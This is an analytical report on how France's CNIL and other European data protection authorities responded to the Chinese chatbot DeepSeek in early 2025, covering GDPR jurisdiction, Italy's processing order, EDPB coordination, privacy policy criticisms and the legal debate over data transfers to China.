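# The CNIL's response to DeepSeek in early 2025

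## The CNIL, European data protection law and DeepSeek before 30 January 2025

The Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL) is France's data protection authority, which supervises how companies and public bodies handle personal data. On 30 January 2025 it announced that its artificial intelligence department was analysing DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that had just become very popular, and that it would question the company behind it. The same day, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

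Both authorities enforce the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. They could still act separately, and at different speeds, because of how the GDPR treats companies with no office in Europe. They also had the recent case of ChatGPT in 2023 to look back on.

### The CNIL and its powers

The CNIL was created by a French law of 6 January 1978 and is independent of the government. According to the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), it had 303 staff and a budget of 30.2 million euros in 2025. It received 20,150 complaints and carried out 323 inspections that year.

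The CNIL created its AI department in 2023. The department has six staff, according to the CNIL's annual report published in May 2026. In her foreword, the CNIL's president, Marie-Laure Denis, writes that it will need more people. She singles out its practical guidance sheets, which explain to companies and public bodies how to build and use AI within data protection law. The "AI department" mentioned in the announcement may have been slightly larger or smaller in January 2025, but it was still a handful of specialists.

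The CNIL can inspect an organisation by visiting its premises, demanding documents, summoning people to a hearing, or examining a service online. Complaints, events in the news and the CNIL's annual programme of priority themes can all prompt an inspection. DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, so a visit was hardly practical, but the CNIL could examine the chatbot online and write to the company for documents.

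If an inspection turns up a problem, the CNIL can send the organisation a formal notice to comply by a deadline. It can also issue binding orders and fines. In 2025 it sent 143 formal notices and imposed 83 sanctions, with fines totalling almost 487 million euros. The GDPR caps fines at 20 million euros or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of its core principles, of people's rights or of the rules on sending data abroad. Both limits are halved for failings of a more administrative kind.

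Questions to a company come well before any of this. An information request is neither a finding of a breach nor a measure against the company, and the regulator does not have to follow it with an inspection.

In January 2025 the CNIL had to work with the GDPR. The first provisions of the EU's AI Act began to apply only on 2 February, three days after the CNIL's announcement, and the French government gave the CNIL its main roles under that law later still.

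### How the GDPR reaches a company with no European office

The GDPR places most of its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed. Under Article 3(2), the regulation covers a controller outside the EU if it processes the data of people in the EU to offer them goods or services, or to monitor their behaviour there. The offer need not involve payment, so a free chatbot also qualifies.

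Under Recital 23 of the GDPR, the test is whether a company evidently envisages serving people in the EU. Using a European language or currency can indicate this, but having a website that can be opened in France is not enough. A foreign company therefore has some room to argue that it never aimed at the European market, though this becomes harder to sustain once it registers European users and keeps serving them.

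A company that Article 3(2) covers must usually appoint an EU representative under Article 27. This is a person or firm in an EU country that authorities and members of the public can contact with questions, complaints or requests for their data. A regulator in Paris can therefore write to the representative rather than to an office in Hangzhou. The company remains responsible for complying with the law.

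DeepSeek had no representative in January 2025. In *DeepSeek One Year Later*, a survey of the regulatory reactions, Christakis and Raj (2026) call the Article 27 duty to appoint one an important enforcement lever. A regulator can see from the outside that a representative is missing, whereas it needs a company's cooperation to find out how the company trains its models. However, this breach falls under the lower ceiling for fines, which is 10 million euros or 2% of turnover.

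A representative is also different from an establishment, which is a real and stable presence such as a subsidiary or branch. Only an establishment lets a company use the "one-stop shop". Under this rule, a company whose processing affects several EU countries deals mainly with one lead authority, that of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. If DeepSeek had had its European headquarters in Dublin, the Irish Data Protection Commission would have led the case. The CNIL would have had a say in the decision but could have acted alone only in exceptional situations, such as when people's rights needed urgent protection.

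DeepSeek had no headquarters in the EU, and the GDPR's definition of cross-border processing requires at least one establishment there. A company without one has no lead authority, so each national authority is competent on its own territory. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, describes the result as a real risk of parallel and fragmented proceedings.

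The CNIL could therefore investigate and fine DeepSeek without another authority's permission, and no other authority's decision bound it. But an Italian order had no effect for users in France. The national authorities can share information and coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), but in January 2025 there was no single European case against DeepSeek that the CNIL could join.

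### DeepSeek and the release of R1

DeepSeek is an AI company from Hangzhou, in eastern China, founded in 2023. It offers a free chatbot on the web and as a phone app. The company became famous for R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem step by step before it answers.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The company's announcement, DeepSeek (2025), is dated that day and states that the model was already live on its website and through its API. Christakis and Raj incorrectly give the release date as 27 January.

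The stock market reacted to DeepSeek on 27 January. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about 17% of its value in one session, nearly 589 billion dollars, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by 3.1%. Investors had been betting that leading AI would require enormous spending and the most advanced chips. DeepSeek had advertised performance on a par with o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI. Yet, as Christakis and Raj point out, it had worked with Nvidia's H800, a chip modified to comply with American export restrictions.

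Christakis and Raj report that, within days of the release, the DeepSeek app overtook ChatGPT at the top of the iPhone App Store in the United States. Looking back on 2025, the Garante (2026) wrote that the app was downloaded millions of times in a few days. Neither the ranking nor the download count shows how many people in France used the chatbot.

R1 is also an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own computers. DeepSeek published it under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, together with six smaller models derived from it. Where users' data goes therefore depends on how they use the model. Someone who types into the company's chatbot sends those words to DeepSeek, whose privacy policy mentioned storage in China. A French firm that runs R1 on its own servers sends nothing to DeepSeek and is itself responsible for its users'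 data.

A regulator's order that DeepSeek stop processing users' data would affect the chatbot but would not stop downloaded copies of the model from running. The CNIL directed its questions at the company as the provider of the chatbot. But the GDPR issue of whether DeepSeek had a lawful basis for any personal data it used in training applies to the model wherever it runs.

### The ChatGPT precedent

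European regulators had dealt with a chatbot's sudden popularity once before. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so every national authority was free to act. Italy's Garante acted first. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, it issued an urgent order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

The Garante's press release, reproduced in *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023) from the legal publisher Otto Schmidt, gave several grounds. OpenAI did not inform the people whose data it collected, and it appeared to have no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its algorithms. ChatGPT also produced false information about people, and nothing kept children from using it. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023)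 reports that OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy and offering to cooperate.

Less than two weeks later the authority named its price for lifting the order. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), a press release of 12 April, gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet the main conditions:

- publish a clear notice about its data processing and show it to Italian users before they sign up;
- stop citing a contract with users as its legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
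- let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, have false information about themselves corrected or erased, and let them object to the use of their data;
- ask users their age at once, and introduce a proper age verification system by 30 September.

ChatGPT was available again in Italy on 28 April, as Fortune (2023) reported. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists the changes to the service, including a form that let users anywhere in Europe keep their chats out of the training data. One national authority's order had changed the service across Europe in about four weeks.

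The other authorities were slower. In April 2023 they set up a ChatGPT task force within the EDPB, which published a report with only preliminary views in May 2024. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the CNIL had its own ChatGPT file with at least five complaints, and by March 2026 no authority except the Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period. The ChatGPT case is the closest guide to how the CNIL handles such matters, and it suggests that a long public silence after the first questions would not be unusual.

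In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of 15 million euros against OpenAI, chiefly for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and for failing to inform people properly. It also faulted the company for not notifying it of the 2023 data breach and for lacking age checks. The Garante (2024) used a new power for the first time, ordering OpenAI to run a six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet about how ChatGPT collects data. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and said it would appeal.

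When DeepSeek became popular a month later, the Italian approach looked like a success. The Garante had blocked first, obtained changes within weeks and later imposed a fine.

In March 2025 Rome's court of first instance suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the Garante's entire decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The court held that the Garante was no longer the right authority to decide the case, and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

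The reason was the one-stop shop. OpenAI had created an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and on 15 February 2024 the Irish authority formally recognised it as the company's EU establishment. The Garante had properly opened its sanctions procedure a few weeks earlier, but did not adopt the fine until 2 November 2024. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion requested by the French and Swedish authorities. Under that opinion, a case passes to the new lead authority if the company gains its first EU establishment before there is a final decision.

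The Garante had sent Ireland the breaches it considered ongoing and kept those that had ended before February 2024. The Tribunale di Roma found no legal basis for this distinction. It reasoned that a court would have to examine the substance of each breach just to determine which authority was competent, and noted that other national authorities had handed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

Lawyers disagree about what happens to such a case next. According to ADVANT Nctm, the case is simply transferred to the Irish authority, which will presumably take it up. *Establish, Then Escape*, an article on the European Law Blog, doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there. If Ireland cannot, no authority can. The EDPB opinion supports the first view, since there would be little point in transferring a case to an authority that cannot decide it. But the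 opinion is not binding, and the question has not yet reached the EU's Court of Justice. The Garante could still have appealed, though the case timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) lists no appeal after the annulment.

*Establish, Then Escape* uses DeepSeek as an example of what could go wrong. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the company in parallel, with no lead authority. If DeepSeek opened an EU office and had it recognised a month before one of them issued a fine, then under the Rome court's reasoning the fine would be invalid, and the other authorities would lose jurisdiction over their pending cases.

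## The CNIL's announcement and the other European actions, January and February 2025

A CNIL spokesperson told Reuters on Thursday 30 January 2025 that the regulator's "AI department is currently analysing this tool", according to the Reuters text carried by Cyprus Mail. The spokesperson added that the CNIL "will question the company that offers the DeepSeek chatbot" to better understand how the system works and what risks it carries for data protection.

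### What the CNIL said and left out

The first sentence describes work that the CNIL had already begun and could do without DeepSeek's help. Its specialists could read the privacy policy, try out the chatbot and examine the R1 model. The word "tool" could mean the chatbot, the model or both.

The second sentence is a promise, but the spokesperson did not say whether the CNIL had already written to DeepSeek or when it would. The CNIL's stated aim was to understand the system, which suggests that it had not yet decided whether anything was wrong.

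The CNIL did not allege a breach, although outsiders could see that DeepSeek had no EU representative. It set no public deadline and did not publish its questions. It also gave French users no advice on whether to use the chatbot or what information to keep out of it, and its spokesperson did not announce an inspection.

AFP's *South Korea, Ireland watchdogs to question DeepSeek on user data* (2025) has the same statement in slightly different English. The CNIL probably gave one prepared answer to any journalist who asked.

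The CNIL had good occasions to say more over the next two weeks, because France was hosting the AI Action Summit in Paris from 6 to 11 February. The CNIL's *AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) lists its president, Marie-Laure Denis, on a panel about cyberattacks and information integrity. Félicien Vallet, who headed the department that was analysing DeepSeek, was scheduled to speak about "sandboxes", in which companies can test AI systems under supervision. The programme also includes a joint event on data governance on 11 February with South Korea's data protection authority, the PIPC. Both authorities had announced questions to DeepSeek by then, but the programme does not mention the company.

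The CNIL's *AI and GDPR* (2025), published on 7 February, presents new recommendations for AI developers. Its main message is that the GDPR leaves room for innovation. Developers may train on large datasets, often including ones they find online, if the data was collected lawfully and the new use is compatible with the original purpose. If a model may memorise personal data, the developer must inform the people concerned. If the developer can't contact them directly, a general notice on its website is sometimes enough.

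These recommendations give some idea of the standard the CNIL might have applied to DeepSeek's training data. The CNIL used them to tell developers how to comply, in a week when several of its neighbours were telling users to be careful with DeepSeek.

### Italy, from questions to an order in two days

Italy's Garante also began with questions, which it sent on Tuesday 28 January to Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence and Beijing DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence, the two companies that run the chatbot. Armangau reports in *Italian data privacy agency probes China's DeepSeek AI* that a letter from the consumer groups Euroconsumers and Altroconsumo prompted the inquiry.

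The Garante's *IA* (2025), a press release of the same day, lists the authority's questions to the companies. It asked which personal data they collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they kept the data on servers in China. It also asked what information they used to train the AI. If they had scraped personal data from the web, they had to explain how they informed the people concerned, including those who had never signed up. They had 20 days to answer.

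The DeepSeek companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

On 30 January the Garante confirmed that the app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores and that the QR code on DeepSeek's website no longer led to it. But the website still worked, and existing users could log in, although DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, which it blamed on "large-scale malicious attacks". The Garante concluded that the companies "unquestionably" offered the service to people in Italy and that the GDPR therefore applied.

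The Garante's reasoning is brief. DeepSeek could have argued that an English-language service available worldwide was not aimed at Italians. The stronger evidence that it was aimed at them is that DeepSeek had offered the app in the Italian stores until that week and still served users who had already registered.

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) required both companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy as soon as they received the order. The regulator found breaches of seven articles of the GDPR and of its chapter on people's rights, including poor information for users, the lack of an EU representative and failure to cooperate with the regulator. It relied on little more than the privacy policy, the companies' reply and its own checks.

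The Garante showed signs of haste. It dated the privacy policy to 5 December 2025, more than ten months in the future; Christakis and Raj give the year as 2024. It also dated DeepSeek's reply to 29 January in the order but to 30 January in the press release on the order, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). In the press release, it called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and announced that it had opened an investigation.

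The Garante declared the processing unlawful on the day it began to investigate. It called the restriction "definitive" but imposed it as an urgent measure until the investigation was complete. In practice the restriction had no end date, and the Garante kept the option of taking further measures.

The order is addressed to the two DeepSeek companies and does not require internet providers or app stores to do anything, although news reports called it a ban or a block. If the companies ignored it, they risked a criminal penalty under Italian law and fines subject to the GDPR's higher maximum. Théodore Christakis, a professor of data law at Grenoble, had already doubted whether such threats would work on a company with no presence in Europe. "Even if they fine them, are they going to pay?" he asked in Armangau's article.

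### Questions, warnings and complaints elsewhere

Between 28 January and 21 February, regulators or campaigners in at least thirteen EU countries took some public step over DeepSeek. Most of the dates in this table come from Christakis and Raj.

| Date (2025) | Country | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Italy | Garante sends questions, with 20 days to answer | Questions |
| 29 January | Ireland | Data Protection Commission requests information | Questions |
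| 29 January | Belgium | Consumer group Testachats complains to the authority | Complaint |
| 30 January | Italy | Garante orders DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | Ban |
| 30 January | France | CNIL says it is analysing DeepSeek and will question the company | Analysis, questions |
| 30 January | Greece | Civil society group Homo Digitalis asks the authority to investigate | Complaint |
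| 31 January | Netherlands | Authority announces an investigation and urges caution | Investigation, warning |
| 31 January | Portugal | Consumer group DECO Proteste complains | Complaint |
| 3 February | Luxembourg | Authority advises users on the risks | Warning |
| 3 February | Spain | Consumer group OCU complains | Complaint |
| 3 February | Croatia | Press reports that the authority has requested information | Questions |
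| 5 February | Greece | Authority confirms that it has opened an investigation | Investigation |
| 7 February | Poland | Authority says it is analysing DeepSeek and advises "extreme caution" | Analysis, warning |
| 11 February | Lithuania | Authority urges people to avoid the app or think before using it | Warning |
| 14 February | Germany | Several state authorities announce a coordinated investigation | Investigation |
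| 21 February | Germany | Lower Saxony's authority points out the risks to users | Warning |

Ireland's action was the most similar to France's. The Irish Data Protection Commission had no lead role in this case and asked DeepSeek only about the data of people in Ireland. A year later, Christakis and Raj found no public information on the outcome of the request.

Each German state has its own data protection authority, and Basic Thinking (2025) reported on 31 January that several of them wanted to examine DeepSeek. Rhineland-Palatinate's authority was more direct than the CNIL. According to stol.it, while the authority was still preparing its examination, a spokeswoman said that the lack of a representative was in itself a breach of the GDPR and punishable by a fine. The investigation that the German authorities announced on 14 February concerned the duty to appoint a representative, according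 to Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* (2025).

Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, gave the most detailed advice. In *DeepSeek and data protection*, it told people never to enter personal or confidential data in the online chatbot and to prefer AI tools that comply with European rules. It also told them not to install the model on any computer system, because of the risk of leaks or misuse. The advice against installation goes well beyond the concern about data reaching DeepSeek, since that problem does not arise with a downloaded copy.

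The CNPD also wrote that DeepSeek's model "has not been designed for European consumers". This was awkward for a regulator to say because it comes close to DeepSeek's own argument that it had never aimed at the European market. Three ministers repeated the point to Luxembourg's parliament a few days later in *Réponse commune à la question parlementaire urgente n°1914* (Delles, Obertin and Margue, 2025). The warning from LfD Niedersachsen (2025), Lower Saxony's authority, opens in almost the same words as the CNPD's.

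The Dutch authority issued a warning about DeepSeek and launched an investigation. Report's *Dutch privacy watchdog to launch investigation into China's DeepSeek AI* (2025), relaying Reuters, dates both to Friday 31 January, but Christakis and Raj date the authority's remarks to the following Monday. The authority pointed out that users who enter other people's information may themselves be breaking privacy law. It also began looking more broadly at how apps send personal data to China, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog warns about uploading info to DeepSeek*.

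Poland's authority, the UODO, was doing much the same work as the CNIL, but it published what it had found so far. *The Personal Data Protection Office recommends caution when using DeepSeek* (2025) bases its advice on "preliminary findings" from the privacy policy, chiefly that DeepSeek might store user data in China. Lithuania's inspectorate, the VDAI, gave similar reasons in *The SDPI recommends exercising caution when using the DeepSeek app* (2025), though it acknowledged that DeepSeek's compliance with the GDPR was "currently not entirely clear".

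The complaints are weaker evidence of what regulators were doing. A complaint gives an authority a case to handle, but it is not a finding and may not result in any action. Belgium's authority confirmed that it had received the complaint from Testachats and declined to say more.

The Greek regulator seems to have acted on its own initiative. Homo Digitalis' *We sign a common CSO statement for the AI Summit* (2025) quotes a letter of 5 February in which the regulator said it had "already initiated" an investigation of both DeepSeek companies. Christakis and Raj date the start to 6 February, the day after the letter. They list no complaint in France, so the CNIL may also have acted on its own initiative, prompted by the news.

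### The EDPB meeting of 11 February

The national authorities discussed DeepSeek together for the first time on record at the EDPB's monthly meeting on 11 February. In Reuters' *Europe's privacy watchdogs to discuss DeepSeek at Tuesday meeting* (2025), published the day before, Denis said they would review the actions they had taken and share information.

The CNIL attended the EDPB meeting, but the minutes, *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025), give no details of its work on DeepSeek. They describe the Italian order, which they call "provisional", and note only that other authorities were looking into the matter. One authority, which the minutes do not name, stressed that developing AI is in principle compatible with the GDPR. The CNIL had published the same message four days earlier. Another authority mentioned complaints by the privacy group noyb about personal data going to companies in China.

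The members then widened the 2023 ChatGPT task force to cover AI enforcement in general and made it the forum for coordinating on DeepSeek. They also agreed to create a quick response team for urgent and sensitive matters. The team was to help authorities coordinate without limiting their power to act alone, so it would not have stopped Italy from issuing its order. On 11 February the team was still a plan, and the EDPB's chair was to draft a proposal.

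The EDPB (2025) announced both decisions in its press release the next day, without naming DeepSeek. *DeepSeek may face further regulatory actions, EU privacy watchdog says* (Foo, 2025) reports that a spokesperson told Reuters that several authorities had "already started actions" and that more might follow.

Foo also names France among the countries whose regulators had "questioned" DeepSeek. This is poor evidence that the CNIL had sent its questions by then, because the same list includes Belgium, whose authority had only confirmed a complaint, and Luxembourg, whose authority had publicly warned users.

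Minutes from the DSK (2025), the conference of Germany's data protection authorities, record that the task force was working on DeepSeek. This gave the CNIL a place to exchange information with the other authorities.

### Acting at once or asking first

At the end of February the CNIL's public position was among the milder ones in Europe, close to those of Ireland and Croatia. Poland and Luxembourg had gone further by warning users. The Dutch, Greek and German authorities had announced investigations, and Italy had issued an order.

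The best argument for the Italian approach is that the possible harm was already happening. People were typing private matters into the chatbot every day, and a European regulator cannot practically retrieve data that a company has stored in China. Basic Thinking reported that the security company Wiz had found more than a million DeepSeek records openly accessible online, including chat logs. DeepSeek closed the leak within an hour, but Wiz thought others had probably found it too. The Garante did not mention the leak in its order, though it would have strengthened the case for urgency.

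DeepSeek's reply also gave the Garante little reason to wait, because a company that denies the law applies to it is unlikely to send a full account of its data processing by the twentieth day. Even without that account, the Garante could see that the privacy policy was only in English and that DeepSeek had no representative.

The ChatGPT case of 2023 is a less convincing argument for a quick order. OpenAI wanted Italian users back and changed its service to get them. DeepSeek had told the Garante that it did not want to be in Italy, so the threat of losing the Italian market had much less force.

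A regulator that asks questions first may learn things it cannot see from outside, such as whose data was used in training and who in China can read users' chats. It also has more time to build a case that will hold up in court. Staffing matters too, and the CNIL's AI department was very small. Vincenzo Tiani of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, said in the IAPP's *How DPAs are trying to keep up with AI advances* that regulators "don't have the time and resources to actively investigate every new thing".

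The South Korean case is the best evidence that questioning DeepSeek can work. The PIPC announced on 31 January that it would question the company. On 15 February, at the PIPC's request, DeepSeek withdrew its app from the Korean app stores. It restored the app in April after making changes. Christakis and Raj attribute this cooperation partly to the PIPC's reputation for tough enforcement. A regulator without that reputation might have achieved less by asking questions.

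The European evidence is harder to interpret. DeepSeek removed its app from the Italian stores after the Garante questioned it but before the Garante issued its order, and it used the removal to argue that the law did not apply to it. On 14 February it issued a privacy policy with a section for European users. By then about a dozen authorities had taken up the matter or received complaints, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change was due to the Italian order.

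The Garante's and the CNIL's responses were also more alike on 30 January than a ban and a set of questions might seem. Like the CNIL, the Garante began by questioning DeepSeek, and it issued its order after receiving the company's answer. The CNIL had only just announced its questions. It would be fairer to compare the Garante's order with what the CNIL did after receiving an answer, but in February the CNIL did not say publicly whether it had received one.

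It is harder to explain why the CNIL gave users no advice in the meantime. A warning requires neither a finding against the company nor its cooperation. The CNIL may have preferred to finish its analysis first because a warning can be wrong or too broad, as Luxembourg's advice against installing the model arguably was. But Poland's authority told people what the privacy policy said about data storage in China before finishing its own analysis.

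## The concerns about transparency and about data held in China

On 30 January 2025 the CNIL's spokesperson mentioned "risks in terms of data protection" without saying what they were. Other authorities, consumer groups and scholars were more specific. Most of them began with DeepSeek's public privacy policy, which was dated 5 December 2024 and replaced on 14 February 2025. The CNIL did not say which of their criticisms it shared.

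### The privacy policy of December 2024

DeepSeek stated in the policy that it collected users' chats, search queries and device information, according to Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* (2025). The Lithuanian authority, the VDAI, noted that DeepSeek also kept uploaded files. Any chatbot company needs most of this data to run its service.

It is harder to see why DeepSeek needed users' "keystroke patterns and rhythms", or how a person types. Christakis and Raj report that the company later told South Korean investigators it had written this part of its privacy policy before deciding what data to collect, and had never collected keystroke data. The policy also covered information from business partners about what users did elsewhere, including what they bought in shops. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user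 data* adds that other companies in DeepSeek's group had access to the data for purposes such as storage, security and research.

Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek told users that it kept their data in China. In *DeepSeek and the China data question*, Christakis describes the December policy as "notably silent" about where data was stored. But in the longer study, he and Raj write that the policy "candidly disclosed" storage in China.

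DeepSeek's privacy policy already disclosed in January 2025 that the company stored data in China. Euroconsumers' *Notification pursuant to Article 144 of the Code* (2025), the consumer groups' complaint to the Garante of 28 January, cites the disclosure, as do the Garante's order two days later and Fortune (2025) on 5 February. All three appeared before DeepSeek changed the text. Journalists in January also quoted the phrase "secure servers located in the People's Republic of China", which DeepSeek kept in its February version. That version, DeepSeek (2025), added a section for European users that repeats the disclosure, which may explain the mistaken impression that the earlier policy lacked it.

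### What DeepSeek did not tell its users

Articles 12 to 14 of the GDPR require a company to tell people clearly what it does with their data, why, on what legal basis and for how long, and what rights they have. Article 13 covers data that people provide themselves, and Article 14 covers data from other sources, such as business partners or the web.

Euroconsumers complained that DeepSeek's privacy policy gave too little detail on how long the company kept data and how users could exercise their rights. DeepSeek wrote that it would keep information "for as long as necessary to provide our Services" and for its other purposes, according to a summary by the U.S. Army Special Operations Command. Article 13 of the GDPR lets a company give criteria instead of a fixed period, but users could not tell from this wording whether DeepSeek would keep a chat for a month or ten years. Users could delete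 their chat history, but Xataka On found no indication of whether this also removed it from DeepSeek's servers.

The Garante also objected that the policy was only in English, although that somewhat supports DeepSeek's claim that it had not entered the Italian market.

Article 6 allows a company to process personal data only on one of six legal bases. They include the person's consent, a contract with that person, and the company's "legitimate interests", unless the person's own interests outweigh them. The Garante found that DeepSeek had not precisely matched its activities to these bases. Euroconsumers made a similar complaint about purposes as broad as "communications", "analytics" and "security".

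DeepSeek could have had a legal basis for answering users' questions, such as a contract with them, even if it never named one. The Garante nonetheless found that DeepSeek had breached Article 6 as well as its duties to inform users. The GDPR gives some support for this finding, because a company must be able to show that its processing is lawful, and DeepSeek had not done so when the Garante asked.

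### Training data and children

A contract is a poor legal basis for training on users' chats, because a chatbot can provide a recipe without the company training its next model on the conversation. In 2023 the Garante had made OpenAI choose between consent and legitimate interests as its basis for training. DeepSeek would have had difficulty relying on either. Users had not clearly consented, and Xataka On saw no option to keep chats out of training, which makes it harder to argue that the company had taken users' interests into account.

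R1's novelty would not have been enough for DeepSeek to pass the balancing test for legitimate interests. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *DeepSeek* (2025) quotes the British data protection authority's view that innovative AI is not "automatically beneficial" and does not automatically pass it. British law is separate from EU law, but its test is much the same.

Data from the web raises a different problem, because the people it describes may never have heard of DeepSeek and have no reason to read its privacy policy. South Korea's authority later established that the company trained its models on users' prompts and on public data, including material from the web. Article 14 does not require a company to contact each person if that would take disproportionate effort. In its recommendations of 7 February 2025, the CNIL accepted that a general notice could sometimes be enough. This was a fairly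 modest standard, yet Christakis and Raj found that even the policy of December 2025 did not meaningfully explain how DeepSeek collected data online or what it filtered out.

Euroconsumers also invoked Article 22, which restricts automated decisions about people. This is its weakest argument, because the article covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan, and training a model on someone's chats is not such a decision.

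The complaint about children is better supported. According to Greenberg's *Italian Data Protection Watchdog Seeks Answers from DeepSeek*, DeepSeek did not recommend the service for people under 18 and asked those between 14 and 18 to read the policy with an adult. Euroconsumers found no details of any age check. The South Korean authority found that DeepSeek's terms barred children under 14 but that nothing stopped them from opening an account.

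Under Article 8 of the GDPR and French law, a child under 15 in France cannot consent to an online service's use of personal data without a parent's involvement. DeepSeek's threshold of 14 was therefore too low for France if it relied on consent. Article 8 does not apply to the other legal bases, and DeepSeek had not clearly named the ones it used, so a parent could not tell whether the rule applied.

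### Security and the exposed database

Article 32 requires security measures appropriate to the risk. The clearest evidence against DeepSeek is the open database that Wiz found in January 2025. According to Christakis, it held users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's programming interface. Lewis Silkin says the researchers found the database "within minutes" and that an attacker could have taken full control of it.

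Leaving private conversations open to the public would be hard to defend as an appropriate security measure under Article 32, although a leak alone does not prove a breach, because even good security sometimes fails. DeepSeek's quick fix limits the damage but does not excuse the original mistake. The Wiz finding also showed what DeepSeek did with data, whereas most of the other concerns that winter rested on the wording of its policy.

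Security experts soon found problems in the apps too. Krebs on Security (2025) reported on 6 February that the apps sent some unencrypted user and device data to Chinese companies and used hard-coded encryption keys, which anyone who takes an app apart may be able to extract. The day before, Fortune reported that the chatbot's login page contained code that could send some login information to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company. The Fortune report is weaker evidence because it concerns only what the code could do.

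### A prompt from Lyon

The dispute over China is about user data held there. For example, if a woman in Lyon asks the DeepSeek app to explain her medical test results, her words go straight from her phone to a DeepSeek server in China.

Chapter V of the GDPR strictly regulates "transfers" of personal data out of the EU. A company can transfer data to a country if the European Commission has issued an adequacy decision for it, but China has none. Without one, the company normally needs safeguards, such as the Commission-approved standard contractual clauses, and must check that they work in practice. Euroconsumers pointed out that DeepSeek's policy mentioned no such safeguards. If Chapter V covers the woman's prompt, DeepSeek has a serious problem, however good its security is.

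The GDPR does not define a transfer. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) fill the gap with a test in three parts, all of which must be met:

1. A controller or processor, the "exporter", is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question.
2. The exporter sends the data, or otherwise makes them available, to another controller or processor, the "importer".
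3. The importer is in a country outside the EU.

DeepSeek is subject to the GDPR because it offers its chatbot to people in France, and it is outside the EU. But the second condition is not met, because the woman is giving DeepSeek her own data, and the EDPB does not count a person who does this as an exporter. DeepSeek has received the prompt but has not yet passed it to anyone.

The EDPB's Example 1 is almost the same case. Maria, who lives in Italy, types her name and address into the website of a clothing company that targets the EU but has no presence there. The EDPB concludes that Chapter V does not apply, although the rest of the GDPR does. This makes practical sense because standard contractual clauses are a contract between an exporter and an importer, and DeepSeek would have no exporter to sign them with.

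The answer changes if the woman is a self-employed accountant who pastes in a client's tax return. She is then the controller of the client's data and is herself transferring them to another controller in China, so she has to comply with Chapter V. This is the legal problem behind the Dutch authority's warning about entering other people's information.

### Christakis and the Berlin authority

Christakis relies on Example 1 to argue that regulators should not use Chapter V against direct collection, because their case would rest on "questionable legal foundations". He mainly criticizes the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025), who reported the app to Apple and Google in June 2025 over the "unlawful transfer of personal data from users of the app to China". According to The Washington Times, the commissioner, Meike Kamp, said DeepSeek had not convincingly shown that users' data had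 protection equivalent to the EU's. An Icelandic government notice on Ísland.is also describes data passing from users to processors in China.

Christakis is right that the woman's prompt is not a transfer when it arrives at DeepSeek. The best argument for Berlin's position concerns what happens to the prompt next. In the EDPB's Example 2, the clothing company hires another firm outside the EU to process Maria's order. Her order is still not a transfer, but the company makes one when it hands her data to the contractor, even if the two firms are in the same country.

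Christakis and Raj report that Berlin did refer to "Chinese data processors". Chapter V applies if DeepSeek stores the woman's prompt on another company's servers or gives an affiliate access to it. There are good reasons to suspect that this happened. The December policy provided for group companies to handle storage, and South Korea's authority found that DeepSeek had sent the full text of users' prompts to another Chinese company, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology. DeepSeek told Europeans in its February policy that storage in China might involve either a "direct provision" of their data or a transfer.

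Berlin could also argue that the EDPB's test is too narrow. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EDPB acknowledges in them that the lack of a definition of a transfer creates legal uncertainty and that there is little case law. Chapter V is meant to stop people from losing protection when their data leave the EU, and the woman's test results do not become safer in China just because she sent them there herself. But the GDPR binds DeepSeek directly, whereas it may not bind the recipient of an ordinary transfer. A national authority would also need a strong reason to depart from guidelines that the authorities adopted together.

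The argument from Example 2 is therefore the better one, but to use it a regulator would have to know who runs the servers, which companies can read the prompts and what contracts they have signed. A privacy policy gives only hints about this, but the CNIL could have asked DeepSeek for such information.

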